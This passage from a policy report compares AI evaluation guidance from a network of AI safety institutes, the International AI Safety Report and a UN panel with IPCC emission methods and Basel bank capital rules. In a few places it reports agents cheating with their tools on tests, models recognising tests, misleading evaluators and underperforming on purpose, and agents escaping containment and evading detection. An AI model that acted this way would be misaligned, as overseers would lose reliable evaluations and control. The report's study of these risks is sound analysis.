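In the invented example, the firm finds that the new model scored 60% and the old one 50%, each on 45 items. The American draft would lead the firm towards a limited claim, such as that the new model did better on these questions but the difference could be due to chance. The Network's guidance would lead it to publish a margin of error, but doesn't explain what the firm could then tell the government.

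The Network's document goes into more detail than AI 800-2 on elicitation, where it takes the three-way split from the British institute, and it also draws on a Singaporean guide to testing AI applications. The members describe it as a complement to AI 800-2. Even so, an evaluator who follows the references will rely heavily on AI 800-2, which the American member wrote and can revise without the other nine. The July guidance still cites the first draft, so a later revision could change the detailed advice behind it.

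### What the guidance leaves out

The members exclude several kinds of evaluation that matter greatly for catastrophic risk, as well as the interpretation of results.

| Left out | What it would show | Why a risk assessment needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tests | What a model can do with tools over many steps | Cyberattacks and loss of control involve actions, not just answers |
| Safeguard tests | How easily someone can get around a model's protections | A dangerous ability matters more if attackers can reach it |
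| Human uplift studies | How much better people do with the model than with, say, an internet search | They measure how far the model raises an attacker's chance of success |
| Propensity tests | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way | A model may be able to evade control but rarely try |
| Expert capability assessments | Whether a model performs specialised work at a professional level | Help with a weapon is dangerous only if it is good enough to use |
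| Interpretation of results | What a score implies outside the test | Developers must get from scores to likelihood and severity |

Uplift studies are probably the most serious omission for weapons risks. Multiple-choice scores cannot replace them, because a model might answer 90% of a virology test correctly and still help a novice very little in a laboratory. A lower-scoring model might help a great deal by correcting a few crucial mistakes.

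Agent tests and propensity tests matter more for loss of control, because a developer assessing this risk needs to know both whether the model can evade control and whether it tends to try. The members note that many of their practices also apply to agent tests, but agent tests bring additional problems. For instance, NIST reports that agents can use their tools to cheat.

The guidance also covers only existing tests. This suits a firm that wants to run a public benchmark, but a developer may need private tests of dangerous abilities, and a published benchmark may be in the model's training data.

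Independent evaluators have asked for a much wider role. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories call on frontier companies to let outsiders examine their systems, serious incidents, and training, oversight and safeguard practices. They also want evaluators to keep editorial control and refuse payments that depend on their findings. The Network wrote its guidance for third-party evaluators but set no conditions for their independence or access to models. The guidance also does not cover how often to repeat a test. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out the same omission in the American draft, and argues that retesting matters when insurers or certifiers rely on the results, since developers keep updating their models.

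### Why the guidance is so narrow

The members say they began with automated evaluations because they expect these to be among the first that new third-party evaluators run. That accounts well for the focus on existing benchmarks and the omission of uplift studies, which require human participants. But it doesn't explain why the guidance leaves out interpretation, since a new evaluator has to explain even its first score to a client. CAISI's draft, which also covers automated tests and is partly intended for third-party evaluators, has a part on analysis and reporting.

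For agents, unsettled science is a better explanation. The members had no agreed way of testing whole systems, and the pass rates from their own exercise were very hard to interpret. The Princeton University researchers evaluated 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Agents often gave different results when they repeated the same task under identical conditions, and overall reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. The researchers were promoting their own way of measuring reliability, but their findings support caution about settling on a method for testing agents too early.

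However, unsettled science cannot explain every gap. The Network's document refers readers to published advice on agent tests and uplift studies, and the members could have summarised that advice as provisional. They did agree on a three-way split, even though they admit its percentages are only rough.

The members may also have been unable to agree on more. The clearest evidence is that participants in San Diego did not reach consensus on how flexible report templates should be, and the July guidance has no section on reporting. But industry representatives took part in those discussions, so the disagreement may not have been between governments. The members have not published minutes or earlier drafts that would show who objected to what.

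The US is an obvious suspect for blocking advice on agents and reporting, given its stated aims and its secrecy about its own tests, but the American draft goes further than the Network's guidance on both subjects. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the framework's text or metrics when it announced in August 2026 that the work was complete. A government that keeps its metrics secret at home will probably not agree to publish similar ones through an international body. But blocking agents and reporting would have meant keeping out advice that the US was already giving to American evaluators.

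Practical reasons and the state of the science probably explain most of the omissions. Disagreement is a more plausible reason for the missing advice on reporting, although the members may have been content to leave that subject to the American draft. The Network calls the omitted evaluations important but says only that they "may be addressed in future publications". UK AISI reports that the members will work on further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

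The US has also begun work on uplift. On November 24, 2026, the American centre, by then called CAISSI, asked for comments on a draft, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The Network's guidance came about six months after the first draft of AI 800-2. If the members use the new draft in the same way, they could agree on advice about uplift by mid-2027.

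## The International AI Safety Report

The Network's guidance contains what ten members could agree on. For the International AI Safety Report, one scientist, Yoshua Bengio, decides the final wording, and governments can only advise him. This has allowed the report to be frank about how little evidence there is that developers' safety measures work. But it describes methods without choosing among them, so it gives developers no procedure for estimating a risk.

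### From Bletchley to a yearly report

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, thirty countries agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio, a computer scientist in Montréal who had won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, to lead the report. The UK also promised to provide the secretariat until the countries agree on a "suitable long-term international home", according to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the UK government's web page for the first full edition.

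The team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and two shorter Key Updates in October and November 2025. The second edition came out on February 3, 2026 (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). As of early December 2026, it appears to be the latest full edition.

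More than 30 people wrote the second edition, most of them from universities and research organisations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists nine secretariat staff at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The UK also holds the copyright, so it probably bears most of the administrative cost. It could end the project by withdrawing its support, but it has no right to change the text.

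### Who has the last word

The rules date from February 2024 and appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Bengio chooses the writers and decides the scope and final wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, with members nominated by governments, meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus, and Bengio decides if they can't. Members who still disagree with the near-final version may have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

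A government's nominee who objects to a finding, for example that companies keep their voluntary commitments unevenly, can argue against it in two meetings and then add a footnote, but cannot remove the finding. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the inspiration for the Report, but governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line.

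These rules formally covered only the first report and its interim version. The second edition describes much the same arrangement, in which the panel gave "technical feedback only" and the writers had full discretion. Governments and companies had no veto over the first edition, but both commented on drafts, and the writers made changes where they thought it necessary. The UK government's statement that neither had any influence over that edition is therefore too strong.

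### Thirty governments, then 29

Governments "back" the Report, as news coverage often puts it, by nominating someone to its panel. Nominating someone is a much smaller commitment than signing a declaration, because each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any of the supporting governments.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists the nominees that 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN sent for the first edition. The American nominee was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, and the Chinese nominee was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The US still had a nominee in July 2025, by then a lawyer at the same department, according to the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. In November 2025, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) still gave the number of countries as 30.

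The second edition lists 29 countries, including China. Of the countries listed in the first edition, only the US is missing. Bengio said at the time that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. The US government did not explain whether it objected to the content or wanted fewer international commitments.

The companies that reviewed drafts show almost the reverse pattern. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the first edition, but the second edition's industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and no Chinese developer. American researchers also wrote much of the text. The Report therefore lost some political weight when the US withdrew, but little access to American expertise.

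### What the 2026 edition covers on risk management

Bengio and colleagues divide risk management into four connected parts and describe 37 practices.

| Part | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7 | Threat modelling, which maps how a harm could come about; rewards for people who report flaws |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 14 | Model evaluations, red teaming, probabilistic risk assessment, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use) |
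| Reducing them | 9 | User vetting, staged release, extra safeguards once a model reaches a set capability |
| Governing the process | 7 | Incident reports, risk registers, protection for whistleblowers |

The International AI Safety Report finds only limited evidence that these risk management practices work in the real world. Too few organisations report incidents or monitor their systems for anyone to tell how much a practice reduces harm, or even how consistently developers apply it. The results of red teaming, for example, depend on who the testers are, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they try and which tools the model can use. Testers with little time or access often miss faults, so a red team that finds no faults has not shown that the risk is low.

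A model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice, a wider problem that the International AI Safety Report calls the evaluation gap. In one experiment the report cites, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models. In a medical study with more than 300,000 real interactions, models that did well on benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

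Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to, for instance because a model can find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Even a sound benchmark omits the variety of real users and their purposes. Nobody can anticipate every way a general-purpose system might fail. The Network's guidance on documentation and error margins mostly helps with the first. Two laboratories could follow it carefully, get identical scores for the empathetic model, and both miss the problem.

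### Developers' frameworks and their thresholds

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework, the kind of document California now requires of large developers. The number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled that year, according to Kyodo News PR Wire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. Most of the frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy.

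The frameworks rest on "if-then" commitments, under which a company will take a certain step if a model reaches a certain capability. The second edition compares these steps, and a selection shows that readers can learn little from the labels alone.

| Developer | Level or threshold | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" | Apply security controls and safeguards |
| Microsoft | "High" | Review further and reduce the risk |
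| Meta | "High" | Not release the model |
| NVIDIA | Highest of five risk scores | Complete a detailed assessment, which an independent committee must approve |
| xAI | Scores on public benchmarks | Apply stronger safeguards in high-risk scenarios |

A "high" rating blocks release at Meta but permits it with safeguards at OpenAI, although Meta may reserve the word for more dangerous models. The table reflects the versions of these documents available in late 2025, and companies revise them often.

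xAI's benchmark scores are numerical, but they measure capability, not the likelihood of harm. Bengio and colleagues note that safety frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. They add that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable.

Some companies judge acceptability by marginal risk, meaning how much a new model adds to the risk from models and other technologies that already exist. This can be reasonable for a single release, but small additions compound. In an invented example, a company accepts any model that raises the existing risk by no more than 10%. After ten releases, each exactly at the limit, the risk is:

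1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the original level

The total risk has more than doubled even though no release has broken the rule. A custodian would have to decide whether to allow the baseline to change with each release.

Legal thresholds based on training computation have a different weakness. Developers can now improve a model's results by letting it use more computation when it answers. That does not add to the computation used in training, so a model below the Californian or European threshold could become more capable without crossing it.

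There is some evidence that the frameworks affect decisions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had reached a dangerous capability threshold. These actions are better evidence than a policy document alone, but they do not show that the safeguards were sufficient. Outside checks remain rare, and there are no standardised audits. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly.

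### How one finding changed in a year

The Report can only inform policy if the text follows the evidence quickly. Its account of the evaluation gap shows how that has worked.

| Edition | What the writers reported |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Good safety evaluations are hard because of the range of risks, weak benchmarks, limited access to systems and the difficulty of assessing effects on society |
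| October 2025 | "A small number of studies", mostly in laboratories, had found models that recognised a test and misled the evaluators |
| February 2026 | It had become more common for models to tell tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release |

In January 2025, Bengio gave four reasons for the gap, and none was that a model might recognise a test. Nine months later, the First Key Update included the subject in its highlights, and in February 2026 the second edition listed it among the main developments since the first. The update came within about three months of July 2025, when the AI safety institutes published their own observations of agents noticing that tools were simulated. The body of the second edition still describes deliberate underperformance as something researchers have observed in experiments.

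The update was necessary because a yearly report goes out of date quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that AI can change significantly within months or even weeks. The first edition was already out of date when it was published, because OpenAI had announced much better test results from a model called o3 after the writing was finished on December 5, 2024. Bengio added a note under his own name saying that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. A body that needed 30 governments to approve such a note could hardly have published it within weeks.

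The first and second editions also use "evaluation gap" differently. In the first, it referred to safety evaluations that were not thorough enough for the rules and company commitments that relied on them. In the second, it refers to the difference between test performance and real-world behaviour. The two meanings overlap, and a review can redefine a term as the science develops. But if a law or standard had adopted the term in 2025, somebody would have had to decide which meaning applied.

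Other findings barely changed between editions. In the first, Bengio reported that computer scientists could not guarantee that a system would never behave in a particular way. The second repeats this in almost the same terms because the problem remained unsolved.

Later events have also raised doubts about the second edition. In February 2026 it concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. That September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, the report's chair described AI agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to evade detection. Both statements may be true, because developers can sometimes regain control of an escaped agent. But a government relying on the second edition in September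 would have read the reassuring judgement and nothing about these incidents.

### The case for recommending nothing

The 2024 rules require the Report to stay neutral on policy, and the Report applies this to risk management too. It describes what developers and regulators do, gives evidence where it is available, and makes no recommendations.

A government can nominate an adviser to the International AI Safety Report without accepting any conclusion about what it should do next. This makes it easy for governments to take part, and helps to explain how the US and China could both sit on the first panel. The International AI Safety Report can also state that safeguards fail or that companies keep their promises unevenly, and officials have less reason to dispute these findings because they do not commit them to a law.

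The American withdrawal shows that neutrality may be necessary for wide support but is not sufficient. The US left even though the Report had not become more prescriptive and its scope had narrowed. The second edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the first had included. The team could still publish without American agreement, which supports the separate case for giving the Chair the last word.

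The Report's neutrality also depends on readers separating it from its chair. Bengio publicly campaigns for action on AI risk, and at the Security Council he accused companies of racing ahead without convincing technical solutions. A government that dislikes this message may distrust the Report, even though it carefully avoids giving advice. Some readers still find advice in it. The International Institute for Sustainable Development writes that the Report "recommends layering multiple approaches", but the Report says only that layers of safeguards offer more robust protection.

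### What a developer can take from it

The Report gives developers a well-referenced list of risk methods. Its table of practices has two sentences on probabilistic risk assessment, the approach closest to the calculation the laws seem to call for. The Report describes it as a way to evaluate risks in complex systems while accounting for uncertainty, and notes that researchers have adapted it for advanced AI. The table does not cover how to choose scenarios, where to get the probabilities or when the result is good enough to use. Developers A and B from the invented calculation could both cite practices from the list and still report 0.2 and 0.6 expected attacks a year.

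The list is not stable enough to serve as a standard either. The first edition had five stages of risk management and the second has four. The Delphi method, in which experts answer repeated questionnaires until their views converge, moved from the stage of identifying risks to the stage of analysing them. Safety cases moved to the analysis stage from the stage of reducing risks. These changes are harmless in a literature review, but a company that had organised its compliance around the 2025 table would have had to reorganise it a year later.

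Critics can fairly object that the report can be neutral on policy without being neutral on methods. Whether one way of estimating risk is more accurate than another is a scientific question, and under the rules the writers should state clearly where experts agree. They could, for example, assess whether an estimate should always give both the total risk and the part a model adds. European regulators could use such judgements when they interpret "state of the art" in the Code of Practice.

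The state of the science is the more serious obstacle. Jackson and colleagues found disagreement among specialists, so Bengio's team could not pick a method now without endorsing one research group's approach on little evidence. The team could still do more to compare the candidates. Even finding that two methods give very different results for the same model would help regulators judge how far to trust either.

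### The Singapore Consensus

Some of the missing work requires new research, which the Report's writers do not carry out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* attempts to set out what that research should be. AI scientists from several countries drew it up through the Singapore Conference on AI, building on the Report's first edition. They published it on May 8, 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

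The priorities fall into three areas: assessing risks, developing safer systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. Measurement and quantitative risk assessment both belong to the first. In the invented calculation, measurement research would establish how far a model raises a novice's chance of success, and whether another laboratory would get the same result. Research on quantitative risk assessment would work out how to combine that factor with the number of attempts and the strength of defences, and how uncertain the resulting estimate is. A shared method needs progress on both, because regulators could not interpret the scores without a way to turn them into a risk estimate, and that estimate would be unreliable if the scores were.

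The consensus is about what researchers should study, which is much easier to agree on than a method, because a company or government can support research into risk estimates without promising to publish any estimates. The document also cannot make anyone fund the work. The second edition of the Report cites the document as one of several voluntary governance initiatives, and still lists how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks as a gap in the evidence. Nine months was too short for a research programme to close that gap, so its persistence is little evidence of whether the priorities were well chosen.

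### The United Nations panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly gave governments a second source of scientific review on AI by creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly asked the panel for yearly assessments that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, a restriction much like the Report's.

| | The Report | The UN panel |
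|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Agreement of 30 countries at Bletchley, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Leadership | Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa |
| Experts | More than 30 writers, with advisers whom 29 countries and three organisations nominated | 40 members from all five UN regions |
| Scope in 2026 | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI across seven domains |
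| Main output in 2026 | Second edition, February | *Preliminary Report*, July |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first assessment on July 1, 2026. The assessment covers seven domains, including economic effects, human rights, child safety and the environment. The seventh covers management, governance and reliability. The central warning, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel plans shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects and a full annual report in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

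The assessment has a much larger audience than the Report. It informed a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that July, for which the UN convened all 193 member states (Brookings, 2026). Most of those states had no nominee on the Report's panel.

The two bodies have reached some of the same conclusions. Both warn that governments need evidence to act, but may act too late if they wait until it is clear. The Report calls this the "evidence dilemma", and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the UN panel's version in nearly identical terms. Bengio leads both bodies, so the similarity is not surprising and should not count as independent confirmation.

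The report and the UN panel overlap less in their detail. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition partly to complement the UN panel, which covers several subjects they dropped. They also devote a chapter to managing frontier risks, while the UN panel must cover that subject alongside education, agriculture and culture. Both cover employment and personal autonomy, where some duplication is hard to avoid.

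### Could the UN take over the Report?

The Report still needs a permanent host, and the UN panel is an obvious candidate. Merging the two would end the Report's dependence on one government and give every UN member a recognised connection to the work. Governments would also no longer have to follow two reviews with the same chair.

A report from the UN would probably not bring back the US, which would not endorse even a report it was free to ignore. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025) reports that American representatives stayed away from the launch of the UN dialogue in September 2025, and that their government opposed international AI governance in a statement at the Security Council.

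The larger risk concerns who would control the text. Before the UN created its panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council with the power to amend the wording and approve the final report. The council would aim for consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority. A single member could not block publication, but a group with just over a third of the votes could, which would give it leverage to demand changes. Under the Report's present rules, the same group could only add footnotes.

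The proposal aimed for political support, and governments find it harder to dismiss a text they have approved. That advantage would matter more if the text contained a method governments had to apply. Speed and frankness matter more for a review of fast-changing evidence, and the Report's current rules protect both. The UN panel could take over the general survey of AI and leave a smaller team to cover frontier risks under the existing rules, but that team would need another funder if the UK stopped paying for it.

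## Two older cases: greenhouse gas inventories and bank capital

None of the three AI bodies has written a procedure for estimating a risk, but two older bodies have maintained similar procedures for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tells countries how to estimate their greenhouse gas emissions, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision tells banks how to estimate the riskiness of their loans. Both offer a simple calculation that users may replace with their own more detailed one. Banks' own estimates differed so much that in 2017 the committee limited how low they could go. As of 2026, the EU is still phasing in the limit, and the US is preparing to do without most of it.

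### One herd, three methods

The IPCC published its main inventory guidelines in 2006 and a refinement in 2019. For most sources of emissions, they offer three methods, called tiers. In Tier 1, a country multiplies a national statistic by a default factor from the guidelines. In Tier 2, it replaces the default with a factor based on its own data. Tier 3 usually involves a detailed national model. The *2019 Refinement to the 2006 IPCC Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Calvo Buendia, Guendehou and colleagues, 2019) describes the two higher tiers as generally more accurate if a country has adequate data for them.

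Cattle give off methane as they digest their feed, and the Tier 1 calculation for this is very short:

emissions = number of animals × methane per animal per year

The IPCC's default factors for cattle run from 41 kg a year in the Indian subcontinent to 138 kg for dairy cows in North America's most productive farms, according to *Risk to rely on soil carbon sequestration to offset global ruminant emissions*. For an invented North American herd of 1 million dairy cows, the result is:

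1,000,000 × 138 kg = 138,000 tonnes of methane

Governments usually want this figure in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so that they can add different gases together. The IPCC guidelines do not choose the conversion factor. Countries that report under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, have agreed to use 28 for methane, but some researchers use 34. The same herd would account for 3.9 million tonnes using the first factor and 4.7 million using the second, a difference of about 21% that comes entirely from the choice of factor. The countries' estimates are comparable only because a second body, the treaty's members, agreed on a factor.

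A single default also fits some herds badly. *Enteric methane emission factors of smallholder dairy farming systems across intensification gradients* (Feyissa, Senbeta and colleagues, 2023) gives Tier 2 factors for the central highlands of Ethiopia. The researchers surveyed 480 households with about 2,500 cattle. They used data on the animals' weight, milk yield and feed to calculate how much energy each kind of animal needed and how much methane it would produce in getting that energy from its feed.

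| Farms | Average weight of a cow | Milk per day | Methane per cow per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 429 kg | 10.4 litres | 73 kg |
| Near towns | 423 kg | 9.0 litres | 69 kg |
| Rural | 294 kg | 1.8 litres | 34 kg |

These factors were lower than the IPCC's defaults, by up to 22% for dairy cows and up to 60% for other cows. A government that relied on the defaults would overstate emissions from these farms and miss how much those emissions vary.

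More detailed methods can still produce different estimates. Feyissa and colleagues estimate 34 kg for rural cows, but cite an earlier Ethiopian estimate of about 58 kg for cattle outside specialised dairy herds. The two groups of researchers may have studied different animals, but they also chose different inputs. Feyissa and colleagues took the digestibility of each feed from earlier studies and put the uncertainty of their factors for adult cows at roughly 16% to 21%. Tier 2 provides the same equations for every country, but the quality of the data still varies between countries.

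According to CCAFS, an agricultural research programme, countries using Tier 2 can either track their herds' diets and productivity continuously or, as Mongolia did, calculate national factors once and reuse them. The second approach is cheaper, but it will miss later changes in feed or milk yield.

### How governments accept the guidelines

Governments nominate experts to write the guidelines. The overview of the 2019 refinement has 21 authors from 15 countries, including China and the United States. Under the IPCC's procedures, other experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments.

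Governments have less control over the wording of a methodology report than over the IPCC's better-known climate assessments, whose summaries they approve line by line. They accept the body of the report as a whole, meaning that they consider it balanced and thorough but have not negotiated each sentence. They go section by section only through the overview. Because the Panel tries to decide by consensus, a determined government can still hold up acceptance at the end, but it cannot easily bargain over an individual emission factor for cattle.

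They have more influence at the start. In October 2016 the Panel agreed on the outline of the refinement, including which chapters to update. The experts who prepared the outline had given priority to sources that mattered globally, so a source that was important in only a few countries might not qualify. The authors could still change chapters that the outline had left alone if consistency required it, and could leave a chapter unchanged if the literature did not justify a new method.

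The IPCC also uses appendices to publish methods that are not ready for its main guidance. Countries may use these methods as a starting point, but ignoring them does not make an inventory incomplete. Methods for emissions from flooded land were in an appendix in 2006 and moved into the main guidance in 2019, once the science had matured. The AI safety institutes could publish methods for agent tests and uplift studies in similar appendices.

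### A treaty duty and outside reviewers

The IPCC cannot require anyone to use its guidelines. Calvo Buendia and colleagues describe them as "relevant but not prescriptive" for reporting under international agreements. The duty to use them comes from the climate treaties. Article 13 of the Paris Agreement requires countries to report inventories based on methods that the IPCC has accepted and the treaty's members have agreed on. In 2018 the members specified the 2006 guidelines. The duty applies only to countries that stay in the agreement, and the US left it in January 2026.

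The rules push countries towards the higher tiers for their most important sources, known as key categories, but allow exceptions for countries that cannot use them. The GHG Management Institute's *Highlights from IPCC Good Practice Guidance*, part of an older training course for inventory reviewers, says that a country without the necessary data may use Tier 1 for an important kind of livestock, but should show that it is collecting better data for future inventories. A country with a small statistics office can therefore take part immediately, but is expected to improve its rough estimate later.

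Governments nominate the reviewers too, but the UN climate secretariat assembles the teams, and nobody reviews their own country. Their training course teaches them to compare the weight, milk yield and feed of a country's animals with the conditions on which its default factor is based. For a Tier 2 estimate, they check whether the country has documented its data and models. Under the Paris Agreement, reviewers can recommend improvements but cannot punish a country for a poor inventory.

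Researchers can also check some estimates against measurements of the atmosphere, using models of how air moves to work backwards from a gas's concentration to its likely emissions. According to Calvo Buendia and colleagues, the most notable recent advances were in applying this method to whole countries. The check isn't precise enough to replace an inventory, but it can reveal errors that a reviewer reading the paperwork would miss.

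### Why an update took 13 years

For most of the 13 years before the 2019 refinement, the IPCC saw no need for a general update to its guidelines, although it published a supplement on wetlands in 2013. In August 2014 the expert group that oversees them concluded that the guidelines were technically sound and did not need fundamental revision, but that some parts might need refining.

The rest of the process took almost five years. The experts ran an online survey and held four meetings in 2015 and 2016 to identify where the science had advanced. The Panel approved the project in April 2016 and its outline that October. Writing and review took about two and a half more years, and the Panel received the finished draft in May 2019.

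There were good reasons to wait before changing methods. Countries need to see whether their emissions are rising or falling, so every change of method means recalculating earlier years. The experts also wanted enough data to support each new emission factor.

But the delay also left some of the defaults out of date. The 2006 guidelines gave yearly values for methane from abandoned underground coal mines only up to 2016, and the IPCC did not publish the next ones until 2019. The livestock factors were also outdated. *Revised methane emissions factors and spatially distributed annual carbon fluxes*, a 2017 study, applied the IPCC's own equations to newer data on animals and manure. Its estimate of global livestock methane for 2011 was 11% higher than the estimate from the 2006 factors, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *Methane emissions from livestock higher than thought except in Europe*.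 The estimate for the US and Canada was 24% higher, while Europe's barely changed. The equations had held up much better than the numbers, which suggests that the IPCC could have updated the numbers more often without revising the method.

The delay continued after the 2019 refinement was published. In 2021 the parties to the Paris Agreement made its use voluntary, so the 2006 method is still the compulsory one in 2026. Countries can comply using either the old default factors or the new ones.

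### When banks model their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mainly their owners' money, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Regulators express the requirement as a ratio:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

To calculate risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, so a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Under the standardised approach, the rules set the weight based on features such as the type of borrower. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank with its supervisor's permission uses its own estimates of how likely a borrower is to default and, in some cases, how much the bank would then lose.

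The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, had sensible reasons to allow this. A bank with detailed records may know far more about its borrowers than a short table of weights could capture. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026), a paper for the think tank CEPS, adds that modelling gives banks a reason to build good systems for measuring risk. But banks profit from low risk weights, because they can lend more with the same capital.

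A bank that reports less risk than its rival may have safer loans or a more lenient model. Published figures are not enough to tell which, so the committee asked a group of banks to assess the same borrowers.

### Thirty-two banks, the same borrowers

Thirty-two large international banks from 13 jurisdictions took part in the exercise in autumn 2012. The data firm Credit Benchmark reports that they supplied risk estimates on more than 1,000 governments, banks and companies to which large banks commonly lend. The portfolio was hypothetical because no participant held that exact set of loans. Because the borrowers were fixed, differences between the results had to come from the banks' methods and data, or from how their supervisors applied the rules.

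The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) found that banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed on how risky each one was. The committee estimated how much this disagreement could change a capital ratio of 10%. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio stayed within one percentage point of that benchmark. For the outliers, it could move by as much as two points in either direction.

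Two points matter more than they may seem to. Suppose three banks each have 10 units of capital and identical loans:

| Risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio |
|---|---|
| 83.3 | 12% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 125 | 8% |

The strictest of these banks assigns its loans 50% more risk than the most lenient one does. An investor who looked only at their capital ratios would think the lenient bank was much safer.

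Banks' results varied least for companies and most for governments. The Basel Committee suggests that a shortage of defaults partly explains this. When borrowers almost never default, banks have few past losses from which to estimate the size of the next one. The most useful finding for AI is probably that banks' results varied most where they had the least experience of the event they were trying to predict.

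The exercise could measure disagreement among the 32 banks without establishing which bank was right. This made it practical, since nobody knew the true risk, but it could not detect an error that all the banks shared. The committee also found that most of the variation in average risk weights across a wider group of more than 100 banks came from real differences in what they owned, so variation alone was not evidence of manipulation.

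Supervisors tried to reduce the unjustified part by inspecting individual models. The European Central Bank's largest such project ran from 2016 to 2021 and produced more than 5,000 findings. According to Arnal and Lannoo, it added about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets, an increase of roughly 12% on the models it reviewed. They report that material differences remained after the project.

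### A limit on the benefit of modelling

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a cruder remedy, the output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give:

required figure = the higher of (modelled total) and (0.725 × standardised total)

In an example from the committee, a bank's approved methods give 76 and the standardised approach gives 140. The bank must use 101.5, which is 72.5% of 140. If capital must be at least 8% of the figure used, the bank needs 8.12 instead of 6.08, about a third more. It still benefits from its models, because it would need 11.2 under the standardised approach alone.

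The output floor applies to the total, so a low estimate for one kind of risk can offset a high one elsewhere. It also mainly constrains the most lenient models and leaves many differences in place. For example, two banks with a standardised total of 140 could report 105 and 135 from their own models, and the floor would affect neither.

Banks object that it can also catch accurate models. At a March 2026 conference panel summarised in Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2026), an industry speaker complained of disproportionate effects on low-risk mortgages and loans to creditworthy companies. A bank whose loans are very safe would have to hold capital as though they were riskier. That is a real cost, but supervisors accepted it because they could not reliably tell whether a low risk estimate came from a safe portfolio or a lenient model. Arnal and Lannoo find little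 support for the claim that capital requirements have held back lending in the euro area.

### Uneven adoption up to late 2026

The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force until its members write them into their own rules. Because of Covid-19, the committee postponed the start date for its final Basel III reforms to January 1, 2023, and the full output floor to January 1, 2028. Some countries moved fairly quickly. A speaker on the Eurofi panel reported that large Japanese banks had been applying the reforms in full since March 2024. The EU, the UK and the US all missed the committee's start date.

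| | Start of the new rules | Output floor | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | January 2025, except for trading rules, now due in January 2027 | Rises from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030 | The Commission has asked whether to change the output floor |
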